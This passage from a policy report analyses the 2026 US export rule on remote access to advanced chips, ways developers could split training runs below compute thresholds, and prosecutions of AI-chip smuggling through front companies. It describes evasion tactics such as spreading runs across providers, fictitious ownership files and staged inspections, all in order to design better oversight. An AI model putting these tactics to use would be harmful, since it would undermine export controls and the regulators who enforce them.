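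The department had not adopted the proposal when the order was revoked, and the revocation removed the basis for the duty to report training runs. The identity checks were also based on an earlier order, which President Trump signed in January 2021, but the department had not put them into force either.

Even if the department had adopted the rule, it would have missed most of the developers who concern New York and California, because it covered only foreign customers. The reports would not have included an American company training a model above 10^26 FLOP on an American cloud. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the scheme to domestic customers who use compute at the frontier.

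### The limit of 12 million TPP

The 2026 rule starts further up the supply chain, with chip sellers. The US had restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies since 2022, but those companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. According to the National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips as the restrictions tightened, and new data centres there sold computing time to China.

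*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Department of Commerce. It restricts the renting of advanced chips by companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. An exporter now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, such companies access to more than 12 million TPP. BIS decides on applications case by case.

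The National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s exceed the limit, since the limit is 12,000,000 TPP and each H100 counts for 15,832. They would fill 95 ordinary eight-chip servers. With Nvidia's newer B200, 334 chips are enough. The limit is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP a year in the 2025 licence exception, which BIS has now withdrawn.

If a restricted company kept 758 H100s busy for a year at 40% utilisation, it could perform

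758 × 31,536,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

This is just short of the EU's threshold and less than a tenth of New York's. Training the test model, which needs 6 × 10^25 FLOP, would take more than six years. But if the company trained with 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, it could reach about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in the year and pass the EU's threshold while exceeding the limit by no more than one chip.

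The limit applies to computing speed, regardless of how long the chips are used. A restricted company that rents 5,000 H100s for one week has access to 79 million TPP, more than six times the limit, but at 40% utilisation it performs only about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that rents 750 H100s for the whole year stays within the limit and performs nearly eight times as many operations at the same utilisation. BIS probably chose speed because an exporter has to decide at the time of sale, before anyone has used the chips. A cloud provider could measure total operations later from its bills, as Egan and Heim proposed, but the rule does not require this.

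According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS adds up the access that all restricted companies receive at one data centre or across linked data centres. Two unrelated Chinese firms each renting 400 H100s would therefore put a data centre over the limit, although neither would exceed it alone. An operator who sells through resellers cannot calculate this total without knowing who the resellers' customers are.

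### What the chip seller has to ask

The rule covers both direct and indirect access, including computing power that reaches a restricted company through an intermediary, according to another article in the National Law Review (2026). A data centre in Malaysia that rents 2,000 H100s to a Singaporean reseller is therefore over the limit if the reseller passes them on to a company in Beijing.

BIS's explanation of the rule goes further. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS as saying that the rule covers a customer from an unrestricted country who trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides the company with models. The seller would then have to understand what its customer's customer does as well as who owns it. If a Singaporean firm rents the chips, trains a model and delivers the finished file to Beijing, it never gives anyone in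 China access to a chip, but on BIS's reading the sale of those chips may still need a licence.

All of this depends on what the exporter knows. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" under US export law includes awareness of a high probability. An exporter who strongly suspects that a data centre serves restricted companies cannot escape liability just because nobody confirmed it.

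A note to the rule, quoted in the National Law Review, sets out how an exporter can show that it did not know. BIS expects the exporter to obtain information from the foreign data centre about how it checks its customers, and to be able to hand this information over. The checks must cover whether persons in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control a customer. BIS says it wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

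If the data centre refuses to answer, or cannot, the note treats this as a warning sign that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'". The exporter must resolve the doubt before proceeding. In practice, it can find other evidence about the customers, apply for a licence or abandon the sale. If it ships the chips anyway, BIS only has to show that the data centre gave insufficient information, not that the exporter was aware of a high probability, as the general definition of knowledge would require. The exporter then has to explain why it went ahead.

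Suppose the owner of the Malaysian data centre orders 1,000 more chips. The server maker asks for the owner's checks on its customers, but the owner has only the name of the Singaporean reseller. If the reseller will not disclose who uses the machines, the owner cannot supply the information and the server maker may lose the sale. The company that has the chips therefore has a reason to press the one that knows the user.

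The duty continues after delivery. An exporter who ships without a licence must tell the buyer that a later change of use may require one. If the data centre later starts serving restricted companies above the limit, its owner or operator must apply for a licence. WilmerHale reads this as covering even operators who had no part in importing the chips. Data centres that were already above the limit when the rule took effect have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence.

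This gives many companies a reason to ask questions, but it does not give BIS a register. Exporters keep their customer checks in their own files until an official asks for them. If an exporter applies for a licence, BIS receives the facts in the application, but if the exporter concludes that the limit does not apply, BIS may never learn the names behind that conclusion. The rule separately requires a licence for the chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the US, so officials will see more of that trade.

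The rule also exempts computing power that restricted companies use only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for users. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new content do not qualify, according to WilmerHale. The same chips can run both kinds of system, so the exemption depends on someone knowing what the customer runs on them. A provider may be able to recognise a large training run, but confirming that a customer used 5,000 chips only for recommendations would be much harder.

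### Can the law on exports control a service?

Renting out computing time is a service, and no chip crosses a border when a customer logs in. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It repeated this position in 2014.

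WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority to impose every part of the new rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It points out that BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended the statute to remote access through cloud services. Congress has not passed the bill. By supporting it, BIS appears to concede that it lacks this power, though it may have wanted Congress to confirm a power it believed it already had.

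BIS's best answer is that the rule regulates chips, which are physical products. Whether an exporter needs a licence to ship them depends on what the buyer will do with them. Export controls have long worked this way, for example by restricting goods meant for weapons programmes. BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of its existing controls, and for new shipments that seems fair.

The argument is weaker for chips that are already installed. If a data centre in Malaysia replaces a Japanese customer with a Chinese one, the machines stay where they are and keep the same owner. BIS treats this change as a "transfer (in-country)", which the export regulations define as a change of end use or end user within a foreign country. That wording gives BIS some support, but if a new customer account counts as a transfer, BIS is in effect licensing the service that it had placed outside the regulations.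 WilmerHale also finds that the rule does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licences for existing services would lift.

A court could therefore uphold the duty on chip sellers and strike down the duty on operators. BIS could then question a data centre whenever it ordered more chips, but would have little power over one that already had enough.

The agency's internal politics may also matter. In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that the government was divided. The rule is interim, and BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, so it may still change the limit or the definitions.

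### Were the earlier rentals lawful?

BIS maintains that some of the renting was already illegal. Since 2023, its regulations have required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country. Many companies thought this restricted only shipments to such an entity. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now says the phrase also covered shipments to a data centre abroad if a restricted company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50% of the total compute. It advises companies that broke this requirement to disclose the violation voluntarily.

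Read this way, the older control catches different data centres from the new one. If a data centre with 1,000 H100s rents 600 of them to a Chinese company, it provides about 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new limit, but the older control applies because the company has 60% of the compute. If a data centre with 10,000 H100s rents 1,000 to the same company, it provides 15.8 million TPP, which is above the new limit, but the older control does not apply on that ground because the company's share is only 10%. An operator has to run both tests, and for the older one it needs to know what share of the whole site's compute its restricted customers used.

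The lawyers are sceptical of BIS's claims about earlier rentals, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls "contestable". The National Law Review notes that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing as a service, and that companies built an industry in Southeast Asia on the assumption that renting was lawful. Egan and Heim, in a paper that mentions the 2023 tightening of the controls, also wrote that nothing restricted access to controlled chips through the cloud.

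BIS can reply that "for" is broader than "to", and that a data centre built entirely for one Chinese customer is hard to describe any other way. This reply is persuasive for such a site, but less so for a general cloud company whose Chinese customer happened to use 51% of its chips. The 50% figure seems not to have been public before November 2026, so a company accused of breaking the older control could reasonably argue that it had no fair warning.

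This dispute affects how much information BIS can expect to receive. An operator who reviews its old customer records for the new rule may find that it broke the 2023 rule as BIS now reads it. It must then either confess or keep quiet about something it has documented. Some operators will avoid that choice by not reviewing their records. BIS would probably get more names by promising leniency for past rentals than by threatening penalties.

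### Data centres in the United States

The rule does not cover chips inside the United States. The National Law Review explains that a chip installed in an American data centre has not been exported, and that both the rule and BIS's commentary refer to foreign data centres. A Chinese company may therefore need to stay below 12 million TPP in Malaysia, but the rule does not limit what it rents in Virginia. Other sanctions and export controls may still apply.

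The location of the data centre matters more than the nationality of its operator. WilmerHale finds no exception to the remote-access limit for foreign sites run by American companies, so under this limit a US cloud provider has to check customers who use its data centres in Malaysia but not those who use its data centres in Virginia. The 2024 proposal applied to foreign customers of US providers, so it would have covered those using the Virginia sites. If the department had adopted it, the two measures together would have covered most of the ways a Chinese company could rent American chips.

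The government can subpoena a provider in Virginia, inspect its premises and, with the right powers, order it to disconnect a customer. It can do much less in Malaysia, which is an argument for treating American sites more leniently. But officials can use their powers at home only after finding out that there is something to investigate, and the rule provides no information about American sites.

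### Why a provider might prefer not to ask

A provider that identifies a restricted customer may have to apply for a licence or give up the business. Suppose, with invented prices, that the customer rents 2,000 H100s all year at $2 per chip-hour. It pays about $35 million, of which the provider keeps a fifth, or $7 million, as profit. If BIS has a 10% chance of discovering the customer's true parent, and discovery would cost the provider less than $70 million, the provider gains on average by not asking who the parent is.

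A fine alone may not be that large, but losing access to future chips could easily be a large penalty, and the presumption of knowledge makes this possible without any investigation by BIS. A data centre that does not answer cannot easily buy more chips from a law-abiding seller, which gives growing companies a strong reason to check their customers. A data centre that already has all the chips it wants for the next three years has much less to fear from its supplier.

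The presumption also catches missing information more reliably than false information. A data centre triggers the warning sign if it admits it does not know who is behind a reseller, but not if it supplies a file naming a plausible but fictitious owner. The seller has a financial interest in accepting the file, because it wants to complete the sale and the file helps to show that it lacked knowledge. It cannot ignore obvious contradictions, but it has little reason to look for subtle ones. The rule would probably produce a lot of paperwork, some of it written mainly to protect whoever has to show it to BIS.

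Cloud providers can lose revenue by checking customers carefully. If one provider demands proof of ownership and another accepts a company name and a payment, some customers will go to the second, including honest ones who dislike delay. Heim and colleagues argue that a national scheme could drive AI work to countries with weaker oversight, so its success depends on several countries adopting it. BIS intends to watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the new rule, and it lists import restrictions and tighter chip controls among the possible consequences.

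Resellers also have an innocent reason for not naming their customers. A reseller's customer list is its most valuable information, and the cloud provider that supplies it could use the list to approach those customers directly and offer a lower price. A reseller that refuses for this reason looks the same on paper as one with something to hide.

An authority could remove this excuse by collecting the two halves of each record separately. The reseller would send it the customer's name and an account number, and the cloud provider would send the chip-hours and type of work for the same account. Only the authority could match them. The 2024 proposal and the 2026 rule both rely instead on suppliers to check the companies they sell to, so a reseller that wants to comply has to trust its supplier with its customers' names.

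## Splitting a training run below the threshold

Even if every cloud provider knew who its customers were, a developer could hide a large training run from each of them by dividing the work among several providers. Splitting means dividing one activity into parts that each fall below a reporting threshold. Banks and prosecutors call this structuring, and research on AI training often uses the same term.

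Suppose the developer of the trillion-parameter version of the test model, which needs 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, splits the training run equally among four cloud providers. Each provider supplies 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which on H100s at 40% utilisation takes about 21 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for 88 days. Each therefore sees a customer at 30% of New York's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of a threshold, but this customer would trigger neither.

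The developer can use the four orders one after another, moving the partly trained model from each provider to the next, and finish in just under a year. It can also use them at the same time, training copies of the model at four sites and combining the results at intervals. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) consider the first arrangement simpler and more economical because the technical work hardly changes.

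Splitting a run is harder when the threshold is lower. To keep every order under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the same developer would need more than a dozen orders. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training, so the developer would run out of providers unless it opened accounts under several names.

### The developer still has to register

Splitting the order hides the run from the providers, but the developer still has the same duty to register. New York and the EU both set their thresholds by the total for the model, and the developer knows that total however many invoices it receives. A developer can buy from four providers and comply by registering, but if it files nothing, it has broken the law and concealed the violation by removing the outside record that might have exposed it.

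New York, California and the EU do not currently require cloud providers to report their customers' training runs, so splitting a run evades few reports from providers. Splitting would matter much more if these jurisdictions required such reports.

Splitting a run also costs money. At the invented price of $2 per chip-hour used earlier, the whole run costs about $168 million. If splitting it added only 1%, the developer would pay an extra $1.7 million, which is more than the $1.04 million that each of ten developers would owe New York in the earlier example. Splitting a run just to avoid that fee would therefore lose money, though a developer might still do it to escape the safety duties or a licence refusal.

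The developer's duty disappears if there is no single developer. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates the work across distant sites, from decentralised training, in which many people contribute chips and nobody is in charge. Policy discussions often confuse the two. A law that puts the duty on "the developer" works for distributed training, but in a fully decentralised run each contributor could truthfully say they had performed only a small share of the operations.

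When Kryś and colleagues wrote, nobody had achieved full decentralisation, and the largest models produced by decentralised training had around 10 billion parameters, a hundredth the size of the model in the example. A later project, Covenant-72B, reached 72 billion. Such projects still have organisers who publish the software and choose the model, so for now an authority could probably treat the organisers as the developer.

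### Bank deposits and cold medicine

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce this duty between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, banks began to report far more transactions, and customers took more trouble to avoid the reports, dividing their cash between accounts or over several days. Congress later made this practice, known as structuring, a crime in its own right.

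Bank customers had little reason to split their deposits while banks were ignoring the reporting rule. Developers may likewise have had little reason to split training runs, because no cloud provider has had to report them. If nobody has yet caught a developer splitting a run, that is weak evidence that developers wouldn't do it once reporting was required.

The separate offence was necessary because the duty to report belonged to the bank. A customer who made two deposits of $9,000 on different days had no report to file. The offence covers the splitting itself, so a prosecutor has to prove why the customer divided the money, but not that the money came from a crime.

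For a developer who already has to register, a similar offence would add little except a charge that is sometimes easier to prove. It would add more where only the supplier has a duty, as under the US export rule. But the motive could be hard to prove, because a developer accused of splitting a run could often say that no single site had enough power. The largest training runs draw well over 100 megawatts, and Kryś and colleagues note that developers already combine several data centres, for example for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, partly because enough power for such a run is hard to find in one place.

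Bank reporting is also expensive. According to Egan and Heim, the 2024 federal budget allocated $229 million to the Treasury office that receives the reports, including money for 350 staff, and US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022 on complying with financial-crime rules. New York's $10.4 million for the RAISE Act is far less than either. But a compute authority would have far fewer customers to watch. Thousands of people deposit $9,000 for ordinary reasons, but $42 million orders like the four in the example are rare enough that an official could ask about each one in person.

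Pharmacies have had a similar problem with pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that can be used to make methamphetamine. US law limits how much one person may buy in a day and in a month, and shops must check the buyer's identity and log the sale. When each shop kept its own log, a buyer who had reached the limit could go to another shop. Electronic systems now link the logs in many states and can block the sale at the counter. Methamphetamine makers responded by recruiting other people to buy the medicine, each within the limit and under their own name.

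Linking the records therefore stopped one person from buying at many shops, but a drug maker could still have many people buy for him. Sharing records between cloud providers would have the same limitation. It would expose a developer who placed four orders under one name, but if the orders came from four companies, the authority would also need to know who owns those companies.

### Adding the parts together in New York

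New York's law already counts some of the parts together. It includes later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot stop at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, call the model finished, and treat another 3 × 10^25 FLOP as a separate project. It also counts affiliates' revenue, so moving the work to a subsidiary with no sales does not help.

A joint venture is a harder case. Suppose two companies, each with revenue of $2 billion, set up an equally owned company that trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If the parents count as affiliates, the venture has more than enough revenue and must register. But affiliation usually depends on control, and each parent can argue that it does not control the venture because it owns only half. If the argument succeeds, the venture has no revenue and does not have to register. Neither do the parents, because they have not trained a model.

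Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and sells it to a second, unrelated company, which improves it with another 3 × 10^25. Neither has performed 10^26 operations, although the finished model took 1.2 × 10^26. If every operation behind the model counted, the second company would be responsible, provided it had enough revenue. It could reply that it had trained only the last quarter of the model. A court would probably prefer to count the whole, since otherwise two firms could avoid the law by splitting the training between them. But the second company might not know the total, because the first was below the threshold and never had to disclose its figure.

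Counting all the compute that went into a model would also cover companies that only modify one. If a large bank downloaded a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and adjusted it slightly, using perhaps a hundred-thousandth as much compute, it would count as having trained a model above the threshold. It would have to register as a frontier developer, even though the work took only a few days.

### The EU's one-third rule

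The European Commission's 2025 guidelines avoid this result by basing the test on the size of the modification. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission treats this threshold as an indication rather than a fixed limit, but the bank would be far below it.

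EU law has no revenue test, so the joint venture must notify the Commission as the provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, whoever owns the venture.

The one-third rule works less well when a second firm improves a model. A first firm might train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold. If a second firm then adds 4 × 10^24, or 44% of the original compute, it becomes the provider of a model trained with 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in all. If it adds only 2.9 × 10^24, or 32%, the total is still almost 1.2 × 10^25, but the first firm stayed below the threshold and the second is not a provider by the one-third rule alone. The Commission could still designate the model on its own initiative if it learned of the model.

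The rule also allows larger modifications as models grow. A third of the test model's 6 × 10^25 FLOP is 2 × 10^25, so another firm could add 1.9 × 10^25 without becoming a provider, although a model trained from scratch with that much compute would require notification. Three firms that each added 30% of the original compute would nearly double the total without any of them reaching a third. In this case the Commission at least knows about the original model, but it may not know who improved it.

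A better test might combine the two approaches. A firm would have to register if the model's total compute were above the threshold and the firm had added more than, say, a tenth of the original compute. That would cover the firm that added 32% but not the bank. Several firms could still avoid registering by adding 9% each, though each transfer of the model adds a firm that knows what happened.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, recommends counting by default all computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters. This count doesn't depend on who sold the computing time, so four orders for one model are added together. The study also proposes that developers give notice when they commit resources to pre-training. A developer who reserved four blocks of compute for one model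 would then have to give notice at the start, even if it planned to use them one at a time over a year. The study concedes that frequent updates make it increasingly difficult to tell a new model from a modified one, which is a serious problem for any rule based on shares of an original model.

### Linked data centres

The US export rule applies its limit of 12 million TPP across "linked data centers" as well as at single sites. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, including over digital links. An operator therefore cannot split a large facility into three connected buildings and claim a separate limit for each.

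It is less clear whether the limit applies when the customer divides the run. Suppose a Chinese company rents 500 H100s from each of four unrelated operators in four countries. It has about 7.9 million TPP at each site and 31.7 million in total, more than two and a half times the limit. If the sites are not linked, none is over the limit. But if the company trains one model across all four, its own software connects them, at least during the run. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes linked sites as sharing computing resources "or workloads", which could cover this case, and BIS says it wants to restrict remote access "including through connected cloud computing". However, the duty applies to exporters and operators, and an operator leasing out 500 chips may not know about the other three. If the customer uses the sites one after another,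 they may never be connected.

So the rule works well for adding up one operator's sites, and the customers at them, but poorly for adding up one customer's purchases. Operators can also lawfully reduce the total. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute they provide to restricted customers from the rest, and encourages the industry to comment on how BIS adds up the sites. If BIS narrows the definition in response, fewer sites will count together.

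The export rule handles the joint venture better than New York's law does. If a Chinese and a Singaporean company each own half of a venture in Singapore, the venture may have no single ultimate parent. But Holland & Knight reads the rule's note on customer checks as covering control as well as ownership. BIS also reads the rule as covering anyone who trains models for a restricted company, so the venture's ownership matters little if it trains the model for its Chinese parent. On that reading, the rule also covers a second firm that improves a Chinese company's model on that company's behalf, provided the compute is above the limit. However, joint venture agreements are private, so the chip seller may never see them.

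### Comparing records across providers

A provider that sees only a quarter of a run can do little alone. Egan and Heim propose that providers share information to identify customers who buy from several of them, but they warn that US antitrust law may restrict this because the providers are competitors. They are somewhat encouraged by a statement from the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission that well-designed sharing of information about cyber threats would be unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

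That precedent may be of limited use, because a list of malicious internet addresses has little commercial value, whereas cloud providers have as much reason as resellers to guard their customer lists. Egan and Heim suggest that the agencies publish guidance or that Congress pass a law protecting the exchange. They also mention cryptographic methods that let two companies identify the customers they share without revealing the others. It would be simpler for each provider to report to the authority, as Seferis and Fist allow, and let officials add up the compute.

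Providers would have to report customers whose purchases are well below the threshold. If m providers can host the work, a developer who needs a total of T must buy at least T/m from one of them. With nine providers and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, T/m is about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or 7.8 million H100-hours. If providers reported every customer above that level, the authority would receive at least one report on any rented run above 10^26 FLOP, and could ask the other eight providers about that customer. In the example, it would receive four reports, and would need to add them up over at least a year to catch a developer who used the providers one after another.

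The total would still be only a reason to ask questions. Egan and Heim note that, with experiments and revisions, developing a model can take two to four times the compute used to train it. A customer billed for 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP may therefore have used 6 × 10^25 or less to train a model, and New York does not require it to register a model of that size.

*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* also recommends monitoring use below the threshold, partly to detect splitting. It adds that a country short of chips could send many small, ordinary computing jobs to foreign clouds and keep its own chips free for training. Even a perfect total of the compute used for each model would not reveal this, because none of the rented compute would go into the model.

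### Can anyone tell that the parts belong together?

Seferis and Fist conclude that detecting split runs is "probably both feasible and practical". Their argument depends on five assumptions: there are fewer than ten capable providers; these providers can record technical data about each job; they know who their customers are; they report large jobs to each other or to a central body; and developers want to finish a frontier model within about 18 months. The last assumption makes the task easier because the authority does not have to prevent every split run. Seferis and Fist would count the method as a success if avoiding detection stretched a run to three years or more, since other developers would have moved ahead by then.

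The weakest assumption is that providers report to each other or to a central body. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that such reporting exists only in part, and that governments in the US, the EU and China would have to coordinate. Kryś and colleagues are more pessimistic and observe that nobody has built such a reporting system. They think an authority might recognise a run spread over several sites from how much data each site exchanges and with whom, but that this would be hard unless providers shared what they saw. In 2025 they judged that work on customer checks and monitoring was not keeping pace with improvements in long-distance training, though they were unsure how likely anyone was to split a run in practice. Their view is largely compatible with that of Seferis and Fist, who describe what a reporting system could detect if it existed.

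A provider must also be able to recognise training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested this on nine types of Nvidia chip. They recorded nine basic readings once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use, without looking at the customer's code or data. They used 1,404 runs of training and other work to build a program that told the two apart with 98.2% accuracy. The other work included graphics, scientific computing and finished models answering queries. The program's accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases that it had not seen before.

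These results are encouraging for measurements that need so few resources, but the largest tests used eight data-centre chips, while each order in the example is for 10,000. The program also wrongly identified about 3% of the other work as training. A provider that checked 10,000 jobs unrelated to training would get about 300 false alarms, so it would make sense to check only the largest customers. Rahman and Tajdari point out that users can adjust the program's sensitivity, and that a regulator would want to catch every training run while a provider would prefer not to accuse honest customers. The program will probably miss more training runs if the provider chooses the setting.

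Even a perfect result would show only that each of the four customers was training something. To show that they were training the same model, the authority would need to find the same name on the accounts, a transfer of the partly trained model from one provider to the next, or a steady exchange of data between the sites. The transfer may be the best evidence of a run that uses the providers in turn, but it happens only three times in the year, and each provider sees only its own side of it.

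A developer can also avoid cloud providers by buying its own chips and spreading them over many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that the hardware would cost about $31 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and $3.8 billion for one of 10^26, so cost deters developers much less at the EU's threshold than at New York's. No cloud provider would have a bill to report, so the authority would have to look for the chips.

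## Front companies and hidden owners

An authority looking for chips would start with the sales records, but the listed buyer may be a front company acting for someone else. A front company can often pass checks without lying about itself, because the checks cover only the company that fills in the form.

Suppose a developer pays a small firm in Texas to order 1,000 servers. The seller asks for the firm's legal name, registration number, address, owner and contact. The firm is real, with an office and a sole owner who answers the telephone, so it can give all these details truthfully without revealing the developer. It has to lie only if the seller asks who will use the servers, and the seller may have no other way to find out.

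An accurate ownership register would expose a developer that secretly owns the Texas firm, but not one that is only the firm's customer, because the register would list only the man in Texas as the owner.

### Operation Gatekeeper

In the clearest AI case involving a hidden customer, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers, and more than $50 million of their funding came from China.

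Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) reports that Hsu had kept Hao Global dormant since 2014 before it agreed to buy 7,032 chips. Running at 40% of their peak, that many chips would pass the EU's training-compute threshold in about six weeks and New York's in about 14 months. Investigators say that about $50 million worth of the technology reached China before they broke up the scheme.

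Hsu owned Hao Global, so an ownership register could have been correct about the company without exposing his lie about who would use the chips. In the first deal, which The Wire China described in March 2026, Hao Global paid the computer maker Lenovo $10.8 million for 60 baseboards, circuit boards that hold up to eight chips each. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the user was in the United States, but the buyer was a company in Shenzhen. For a later order of $55.6 million, he named an AI company in Thailand as the user. Lenovo says that Hsu falsified his paperwork and assurances, and the court documents do not suggest that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

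The buyer behind the later order, a Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global, may itself have had a hidden owner. On paper it belongs to one person, Wang Lei. The Wire China found that someone had set up Fortune Global's website with an email address from Shengda, a logistics company in mainland China, and that one of Fortune Global's suppliers had called it a Shengda subsidiary. The two companies have no recorded ownership link, so a search of the Hong Kong company register would have shown Wang Lei as the owner and given no obvious reason to doubt it.

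Fortune Global sent Hao Global $1.5 million on January 15, 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit. Lenovo would have learned more by asking where the deposit came from than by asking who owned Hao Global. Asking about the source of the money would not always have been enough, because other payments passed through several countries before reaching Texas.

Neither of the known breakthroughs in the case came from a customer check. In February 2025, federal agents stopped a shipment in Atlanta. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China, Trump's DOJ* reports that the shipment's papers misclassified the goods. In May, the agents received information about chips in a New Jersey warehouse.

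Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who have pleaded not guilty. The Justice Department alleges that Gong's workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, Sandkyan. It alleges that Yuan recruited people to inspect the relabelled chips and agreed to tell them not to say the goods were going to China.

The inspections seem to have been real, although Park (2025), in *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, calls them "sham inspections" intended to mislead the US authorities. According to The Wire China, agents had secretly removed the chips, the smugglers thought that thieves had taken them, and inspectors came to examine the chips for the buyers before someone paid a $1 million ransom. The alleged deception was in what the inspectors were to say and in a story that Yuan discussed giving the authorities.

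### Other cases before the courts

Prosecutors describe a staged inspection in a case involving about $2.5 billion of technology. The Straits Times' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor for the server maker Super Micro, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. According to the indictment, he helped set out "dummy" servers for a Commerce Department officer after the real ones had gone to China.

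Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty in the same case. Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) describes the alleged buyer as a "pass-through" company in Southeast Asia. If the indictment is right, an officer visited the correct address, saw servers there, and still received false information about where the chips were.

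In November 2025, prosecutors accused four people of using a company called Janford Realtor to send Nvidia chips and ten HP supercomputers to China. *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025) reports allegations that one defendant acted as the company's agent and another managed it. The company's name suggests a real estate business, so a seller might have questioned why it wanted supercomputers.

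Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in California, faces charges of smuggling more than $300 million of hardware to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). The indictment alleges that he gave manufacturers false documents naming users in Malaysia and Singapore. A packing list showed 27 servers going to Kuala Lumpur, but prosecutors say one of his associates later told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone on to China.

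### The subsidiary that was not on the list

Aivres, a server company in Silicon Valley, did not need to hide that it is a US subsidiary of Inspur, one of the world's largest server makers. The United States added Inspur to its Entity List in March 2023, and suppliers need a licence to send US goods to companies on this list. A New York Times investigation carried by The Indian Express reports that the sign outside the office changed from Inspur to Aivres soon after the listing.

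The restriction applied to the companies the government had named. In 2025 the government added some of Inspur's subsidiaries to the list, but not Aivres. From April 2024 to February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia, including more than $3 billion of computers containing advanced Nvidia chips and related equipment. The customers included data centres that serve Alibaba and ByteDance. These figures come from trade records that the newspaper analysed with the data firm ImportGenius.

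Nobody has proved that these exports were illegal, and the newspaper reported no charges. US law forbids any company to buy restricted products on behalf of a blacklisted one, so the legality of the exports depends largely on whether Aivres was acting for Inspur or for itself. An analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis said that Aivres used the same servers, employees and offices as its parent. Federal officials had begun an inquiry, but the newspaper could not establish how far it had gone. Inspur and Aivres did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

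An ownership register would have added little, because the link to Inspur was already known. The list needed a rule extending restrictions on a parent company to its subsidiaries. BIS adopted one in September 2025 for companies at least 50% owned by listed firms, but suspended it for a year that November during a trade truce with China. Such a rule spares officials from naming every subsidiary, but it gives a listed company a reason to reduce its stake to below 50%.

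### The parent-company test

The 2023 control on advanced chips already depends on the buyer's ultimate parent, so it covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. Many companies later doubted that this requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains that a broader rule moved the requirement to another part of the regulations in January 2025, and that BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the broader rule's new requirements.

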